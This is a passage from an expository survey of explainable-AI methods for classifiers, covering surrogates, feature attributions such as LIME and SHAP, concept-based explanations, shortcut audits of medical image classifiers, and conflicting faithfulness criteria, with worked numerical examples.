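Neither planted-shortcut experiment included a surrogate model. The closest evidence comes from studies that test whether surrogates help people predict what a classifier will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two such tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the classifier's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts the output for an edited version.

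The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the classifier's outputs without explanations, studied explanations, then predicted the same cases again. The classifier was wrong on half of the original inputs, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, which removed an advantage anchors had in their original study.

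| | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME | +11.3 points | +1.0 point |
| Change with anchors | +5.0 points | +1.7 points |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The study tested five kinds of explanation on both datasets, which made ten comparisons. If none of the explanations helped and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. But the study was small, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from anchors.

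One review shows how both surrogates can fail. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its rating after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and altered two other words. The anchor was "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the edited review. LIME gave five words weights under 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91, which suggested that no single word mattered much. The classifier rated the edited review negative, and only seven of the 13 predictions participants made after seeing an explanation were right.

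People also couldn't tell which explanations helped them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated higher. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) found a sharper mismatch for classifiers that detect AI-written text. SHAP helped users most, but they rated LIME the most useful of the three methods, even though they got worse at predicting the detectors after seeing its explanations.

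More recent work also suggests that a bad explanation can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who trained with uninformative explanations predicted an image classifier less well than people who trained with none. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. When the explanation comes from a surrogate, a person's prediction can also match the surrogate without matching the classifier. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares decision-tree rules with the weights of a linear formula, treats agreement with the surrogate and agreement with the classifier as separate outcomes.

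Predicting the classifier's answers well wouldn't show that someone had found a shortcut either. Suppose every pre-puberty X-ray in a test has a hospital tag and no other X-ray does. Someone who thinks the classifier looks at the bones will predict its answers about as well as someone who knows it uses the tag. To distinguish these two people, the test would have to include tagged X-rays of older children, and its designer would need to suspect the tag first.

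### Redrawing skin until the diagnosis changes

An audit of skin-cancer classifiers did find cues that nobody had listed in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined how five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier, they trained generators to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.

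A redrawn picture had to look like a real photograph and get the intended classification. It also had to stay close enough to the original that the generator could roughly restore it. The researchers adapted an earlier method so that the generator would change only what affected the classifier's output.

Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which. For the first 100 pairs, each described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the remaining comparisons, but the dermatologists could still add to it.

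For every classifier, the most common difference was the lesion's darkness, which dermatologists also use. But the dermatologists also noted hair, brown spots and grooves on the surrounding skin, and a pink tint over the whole picture. A heat map would probably have missed the tint, just as it would miss a sepia tone.

To check the effect of tint, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs and ran the classifiers again. Making the pictures pinker moved one classifier's output towards "benign" and another's towards "malignant", as the redrawn pictures had suggested. They couldn't check most other cues this way because they couldn't reliably change, say, a pigment pattern alone. The evidence for those cues therefore depends on the generator, which may change several things together. For example, darker surrounding skin tended to go with "malignant", especially for a classifier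 trained only on light skin, but the pictures can't show whether that classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting.

The audit took a lot of work. Each dermatologist compared versions of 192 photographs for each of five classifiers, or 960 pairs, which took roughly 24 hours at about half an hour for every 20 pairs. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar procedure in which experts from several disciplines interpret the differences.

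Nobody had planted a shortcut in these classifiers, so the audit can't show how many cues it missed. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the photographs, such as patches. For the same reason, it might miss a hospital tag that appears on only a few X-rays.

### Why a suspicion makes it easier

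An engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can paste it onto X-rays from other classes and count how many decisions change. Adebayo and colleagues calculated the spurious score this way, and the test doesn't require any explanation of the classifier's decisions.

If she doesn't already suspect the tag, she needs luck at several points. To see it in a heat map, she must pick an X-ray that has a tag and ask about the class that the tag signals. If one X-ray in 50 has a tag and she inspects 20 at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them does. With TCAV, she has to think of testing "tag" as a concept. Even if she finds a cue, she may not be able to tell whether it is a shortcut. For example, brown spots around a lesion aren't part of any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate sun exposure, which is a real risk factor.

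False alarms also matter more in a search. Suppose a method flags 90% of the cues that a classifier uses and 10% of those it doesn't. If the engineer already thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier uses the tag, a flag raises that to 90%. If she instead uses the same method to screen 100 possible cues, and the classifier uses only one of them, she should expect about ten false flags, and any given flag has only about an 8% chance of being right.

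One remedy is to search for many possible shortcuts and test each by changing the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as short code that can check any text for the pattern. The system keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label. It then edits each pattern out of some examples, while trying to preserve their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

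Ten patterns reached the final stage. BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though this pattern raised the odds of a "contradiction" label tenfold in the training data. Without the editing step, it would have been wrongly flagged as a shortcut the networks use.

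This result is promising, but most of the patterns were versions of biases that researchers had already documented, and the language model may have read about them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) instead group the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and have people review the groups. In tests with shortcuts they controlled, this revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to recognise what the sounds in a group have in common. UNMASK avoids that step because its patterns are already in words and code, but it can't find shortcuts based on topic or writing style, which can't be expressed as simple rules about the text.

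## What the three types share and where they differ

LIME is both a surrogate method and an attribution method, and such overlap is common. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proved that eight well-known attribution methods, including several that use only gradients, fit a simple formula to the classifier near one input.

### Eight methods, one recipe

To produce an explanation of this kind, start from the input x and choose a neighbourhood Z, which is a rule for generating altered copies of x at random. Then choose a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a simple formula g matches the classifier f on one copy z. The explanation is the formula with the smallest average loss:

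g* = the g that minimises E_{z∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, z) ]

In all eight methods, g is a weighted sum and its weights are the attributions. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Altered copies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Squared error |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, with more weight on copies near the original | Squared error |
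| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, with weights that produce Shapley values | Squared error |
| C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features | Random noise added to the features | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the features | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | All features multiplied by one random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
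| Gradient times input | The same, as the factor approaches 1 | Gradient matching |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g. Gradient matching compares their slopes:

ℓ = ‖∇f(z) − ∇g(z)‖²

A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere. The single slope closest to a collection of slopes, in squared distance, is their average, so the weighted sum that best matches the classifier's slopes over many noisy copies of an input has the classifier's average gradient as its slope. SmoothGrad computes this average. For the toy spam filter, multiplying both features by a factor α gives a slope of 0.2 + 0.5α for "money". The average of that slope as α runs from 0 to 1 is 0.45, the same figure that integrated gradients gives.

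The definition requires f and g to take the same inputs. For a photograph, LIME's line takes a list of visible patches while the classifier takes pixels, so strictly speaking the line approximates a function of patches.

The result covers much of feature attribution, but some methods don't fit the recipe. Han and colleagues list guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Grad-CAM among the exceptions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the horse maps, isn't one of the eight.

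### Where the error goes

No linear fit can reproduce the joint term, 0.5mu, in the toy filter's score of 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.1u + 0.5mu. In the table, the first and last fits are LIME's, for two of the weightings tried earlier, and the middle one is KernelSHAP's.

| Message | True score | Fitted to the message and its single removals | Tied to the full and empty messages | All four weighted equally |
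|---|---|---|---|---|
| "money", unknown sender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| "money", known sender | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| no "money", unknown sender | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.025 |

The coefficients of the first fit, −0.4 + 0.7m + 0.6u, are the removal numbers. The fit matches the classifier's score exactly on three of the four messages and is wrong only on the message with neither feature, where it gives −0.4 instead of 0.1.

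KernelSHAP's line has to be exact for the full message and for the empty one. That fixes the constant at 0.1 and makes the coefficients, a for "money" and b for the unknown sender, add up to 0.8. The only remaining choice is how to split the 0.8, so the fit minimises

(0.3 − 0.1 − a)² + (0.2 − 0.1 − b)², with a + b = 0.8

The answer is a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which are the Shapley values. The line overestimates each of the two messages in between by 0.25.

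With n features, the weight of a copy that keeps k of them is

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that KernelSHAP handles those two cases as exact conditions, and that the condition on the full input is completeness. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) traces the idea to earlier work in game theory, where researchers fitted additive formulas to games and found that different weights led to different recognisable ways of sharing out a result. Lundberg and Lee used the weights that make a regression like LIME's return Shapley values.

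These weights are less local than LIME's, which fall steadily as copies get further from the original. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one gets a weight of 0.1, the same as a copy that keeps nine, while a copy that keeps five gets 0.0014. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that the choice of weights substantially changes how the two methods attribute non-linear effects. It also reports that, for decision trees with 10 and 100 features, regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than the usual approach of sampling orders of arrival.

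In all three lines of the table, the sizes of the four errors add up to 0.5, the smallest total a weighted sum can achieve. If we take the score with both features, subtract the two scores with one feature, and add the score with neither, the filter gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, while any weighted sum gives 0, so the sizes of its four errors must add up to at least 0.5. The fitting method only determines whether the error falls on one message, two or all four.

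Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the set of simple formulas allowed as explanations, and let

d(f, G) = min_{g in G} max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

be the smallest worst-case loss that any of them can achieve over all inputs. Then however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst loss is at least d(f, G). The proof is short. The explanation is itself a formula in G, so its loss must reach d(f, G) at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. For the toy filter, every line misses the score of at least one message by 0.125 or more.

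The theorem is trivial when the classifier is itself a weighted sum, because d(f, G) is then zero. It also doesn't show that the inputs where an explanation fails matter to anyone. A prediction of −0.4 for messages with neither feature is harmless if the user only wants to know about the message in the spam folder, but a serious flaw in a summary of a whole inbox, where most messages may have neither.

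The choice of neighbourhood also affects the results when researchers compare methods. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked least important. If a method ranks features well, these changes should barely affect the output. Methods that remove or scale features did best when the researchers set these features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise. The same effect may partly explain why plain gradients sometimes beat SHAP when Bilodeau and colleagues moved each feature by at most 10% of its range.

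To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement. If the classifier is already a simple formula of the kind being fitted, the method should recover that formula. Suppose a lender's score is 0.01 times income in thousands of euros. For an applicant on €30,000, the gradient gives 0.01, the correct weight, whereas gradient times input gives 0.3. Han and colleagues count the second answer as a failure and recommend leaving out the multiplication for continuous data. That seems too strict for someone who wants to divide a score among its inputs, because income did contribute 0.3. But only the gradient shows how much another €1,000 would add to the score.

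### Concepts in place of pixels

The features in this recipe need not be pixels or words. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers use the same techniques to attribute a decision to training examples or to parts of a network. Datamodels, for instance, fits a linear model that predicts a classifier's output based on which examples were in its training set, much as LIME predicts it based on which patches are visible. This takes a lot of computation because every altered training set requires a newly trained classifier.

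*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) runs LIME and KernelSHAP over concepts, such as objects in a photograph or topics in a text. To remove a concept, an image generator might erase a child from a photograph, or a language model might rewrite a review without one of its topics. The classifier scores each new version, and the regression works as before. On average, the new versions met the requested conditions 96.8% of the time. Using concepts improved fidelity by an average of 56.8% across LIME, KernelSHAP, Anchors and a fourth method called LORE.

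However, both steps depend on other models. The accuracy check covers only the listed concepts, so any other change a generator makes could affect the explanation. For film reviews and news articles, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and checked the rewritten texts, so errors in how GPT-4o interpreted a concept could have gone unnoticed.

The same approach works for concepts inside a network. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split a classifier into a part h that turns a picture into activations and a part g that turns activations into a score. An encoder E reads off the amount of each concept, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from these amounts. Running the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activations gives

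f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

Concept importance is then feature attribution with concept amounts as the inputs. It can be measured by removing one concept and recording how far the score falls, by adding one concept to an empty list and recording how far the score rises, or by multiplying each amount by the score's gradient. When D and g are both weighted sums, possibly plus a constant, all three methods give the same attributions, and these plus a baseline add up exactly to f_A.

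But f_A is a reconstruction, and its score may differ from the classifier's. Suppose a picture produces activations of (2, 1) and the classifier's score is three times the first plus the second, which is 7. If the only concept has the direction (1, 0), the encoder outputs an amount of 2, the decoder returns (2, 0) and the rebuilt score is 6. The concept correctly gets credit for all 6, but the remaining 1 in the classifier's score came from the second neuron, which the concept doesn't cover.

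To test whether such an explanation is faithful, one must therefore compare f_A with the classifier on many pictures, as one would with a surrogate. Unlike an ordinary surrogate, f_A is made by copying activations instead of outputs, and it usually keeps part of the original classifier. The 2026 benchmark of concept methods for object recognition made a similar comparison after adding up the concepts.

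Kůr and colleagues prove two limits on the error:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The attribution error is the typical difference between the classifier's score and the sum of the baseline and the attributions. The fidelity error is the difference between the classifier and f_A, and the additivity error is the difference between f_A and that sum. L is the largest factor by which g can amplify a change in the activations. In the example, L is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and the reconstruction error is 1, so the fidelity error, which is actually 1, can't exceed about 3.16.

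The limit was similarly loose on a real network. With between 5 and 50 concepts extracted from a ResNet-50, the fidelity error just before the final layer was about a quarter of the limit, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. With a non-linear decoder, the limit on the attribution error was hundreds or thousands of times too large, making it almost useless to a user. Kůr and colleagues also trained new formulas to predict the classifier's outputs from the same concept amounts. These reduced the error by at most about 9%, which suggests that the concepts themselves lacked most of the missing information.

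None of these measurements involves the concepts' names, and Kůr and colleagues say that the concepts' meaning needs a separate evaluation.

### What still separates them

Although the calculations overlap, the results of the three types have different uses. Only a surrogate can predict new cases. The attributions 0.45 and 0.35 can't, because they lack a constant. Two different lines in the table above share these attributions, but only one would classify a friend's email about money as spam.

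Only concepts supply new vocabulary, such as "sepia-toned". In the terms of Renftle and colleagues, attributions and surrogates approximate, while concepts translate.

Only attribution has to use the classifier's original inputs. A surrogate can use the same inputs or others, as the rule about greetings by name did. A concept explanation replaces the inputs with human concepts. An applicant looking for a mistake in a credit file needs to know about a specific entry that the classifier received, such as a late payment in March. A concept such as "poor financial discipline" doesn't identify an entry the applicant could correct.

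### Making attributions predict

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn attributions into predictions. For each feature, they sort its values across many cases into 20 bins, average the attributions in each bin and join the averages into a curve. To predict the classifier's output for a new case, they read each feature's effect from its curve and add the effects to a constant. They score the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the predictions reproduce. Always predicting the average output scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

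If the four messages to the toy filter are equally common, this construction turns SHAP's attributions into the equal-weights line in the table above, which has an R² of 0.84. No sum of separate effects could do better, because the other 16% of the variation comes from the joint term.

The study compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average output when every case is given the same value of one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in a feature. These are the averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model.

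| Method | Curves as they are | Each curve rescaled to fit | Curve values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The last column shows that the predictions depend on the explanations' content. LIME improves most from rescaling because its regression shrinks the coefficients. Much of its information is present but on the wrong scale, which is another reason to be careful about quoting LIME's numbers.

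SHAP's lead depends on features being related to one another. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence (PDP) curves gives the best possible sum of separate effects. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are usually related.

The test discards some of the detail in local explanations. With the four toy messages as the population, SHAP gives "money" 0.29 in the message from an unknown sender and 0.16 in the one from a known sender, but the curve uses the average, 0.225, for both. A low R² may therefore partly reflect this averaging, even if the individual attributions were accurate.

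Selbæk and Hammer also warn against an easier construction, which predicts a new case by averaging the total SHAP attributions of similar cases. Because SHAP satisfies completeness, each total equals the classifier's score minus the average score, however SHAP divides it among the features. If someone assigned a refused applicant's entire total to an irrelevant feature, such as a house move, the predictions wouldn't change. Correct totals are therefore no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

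They see their results as weighing somewhat against Rudin's advice to use readable models. In tests on real outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUROC of 0.917, a readable additive model trained directly on the outcomes had 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP had 0.895. But the black boxes' advantage presumably comes mostly from joint effects, which the SHAP predictor leaves out. A user who relies on the SHAP curves therefore learns about as much as the readable model would have shown, and the extra accuracy remains unexplained. If so, the results support Rudin's advice at least as much as they count against it.

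### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Han and colleagues' experiment showed that changing the test can change which method performs best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common criteria can each rank a different explanation of the same decision highest. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the classifier's score when the input changes. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the most important features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed.

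Their example has four features, here called A to D, and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. But A does little without C and D. With only A and B present, the score is 1, compared with 7 for only B and C, 6 for only C and D, and 5 for only A and D.

| Attributions to A, B, C, D | Infidelity for single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost without the top two (higher is better) |
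|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes out best once. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because a list of attributions is ambiguous. It could mean that the score will fall by these amounts, that the decision needs the top features, or that those features are enough. They rewrite eight published criteria as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, all eight criteria require an accurate account of the model's behaviour but differ in details that this requirement leaves open.

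Even a single criterion can rank explanations in the opposite order when the inputs are altered differently. When one feature at a time is removed from the toy spam message, the removal numbers, 0.7 and 0.6, have an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values underestimate each fall in the classifier's output by 0.25. When both features are removed together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 0.8, while the removal numbers predict 1.3.

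Some disagreements arise simply because a criterion doesn't measure faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six criteria rated the originals as better. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether attributions rise and fall with changes in the score, did so 98% of the time on average. Infidelity rated the original as better than a shuffled version only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two criteria that give better ratings to explanations concentrated on a few features averaged 32% and 35%, because noise often makes an explanation look more concentrated.

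Where the criteria are sound, the choice has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in credit refusal letters. It compares the applicant with an approved profile and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Each of the two joint factors gets a Shapley value of 2, so a letter that lists two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would remove 4 points, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

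Ranking factors by single corrections would fix this letter but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would give no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law's purposes settle how to treat joint effects. They are more definite that the approved profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to show where the application fell short. The bank's illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. A lender could reasonably compute both rankings and look closely at any factor that ranks high on only one.

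### The three types side by side

Describing different methods in one framework doesn't show that any of them is faithful, as *GFGE* says of its own scheme. Each type still needs its own check, and the results hold only for the stated baseline, inputs or concept examples.

| Type | Question it answers | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Check that would expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
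| Feature attribution | How does this score depend on each input, or divide among them? | The effect of the changes the method measured, or each input's share under a stated rule | That an input is informative about the label, or what an untested change would do | Change the input, rerun the classifier and compare the result with what the attribution implies |
| Surrogate model | What simpler rule gives nearly the same answers? | How often the rule agrees with the classifier on stated inputs | That the classifier uses the same features or reasoning | Compare the two on new inputs, especially where features that usually occur together are separated |
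| Concept-based explanation | Which properties that people can name does the decision depend on? | How the score responds to a concept as particular examples or labels define it | That the name fits, or that no important concept is missing | Change only the named property and rerun the classifier, then measure how much of the score the listed concepts can rebuild |
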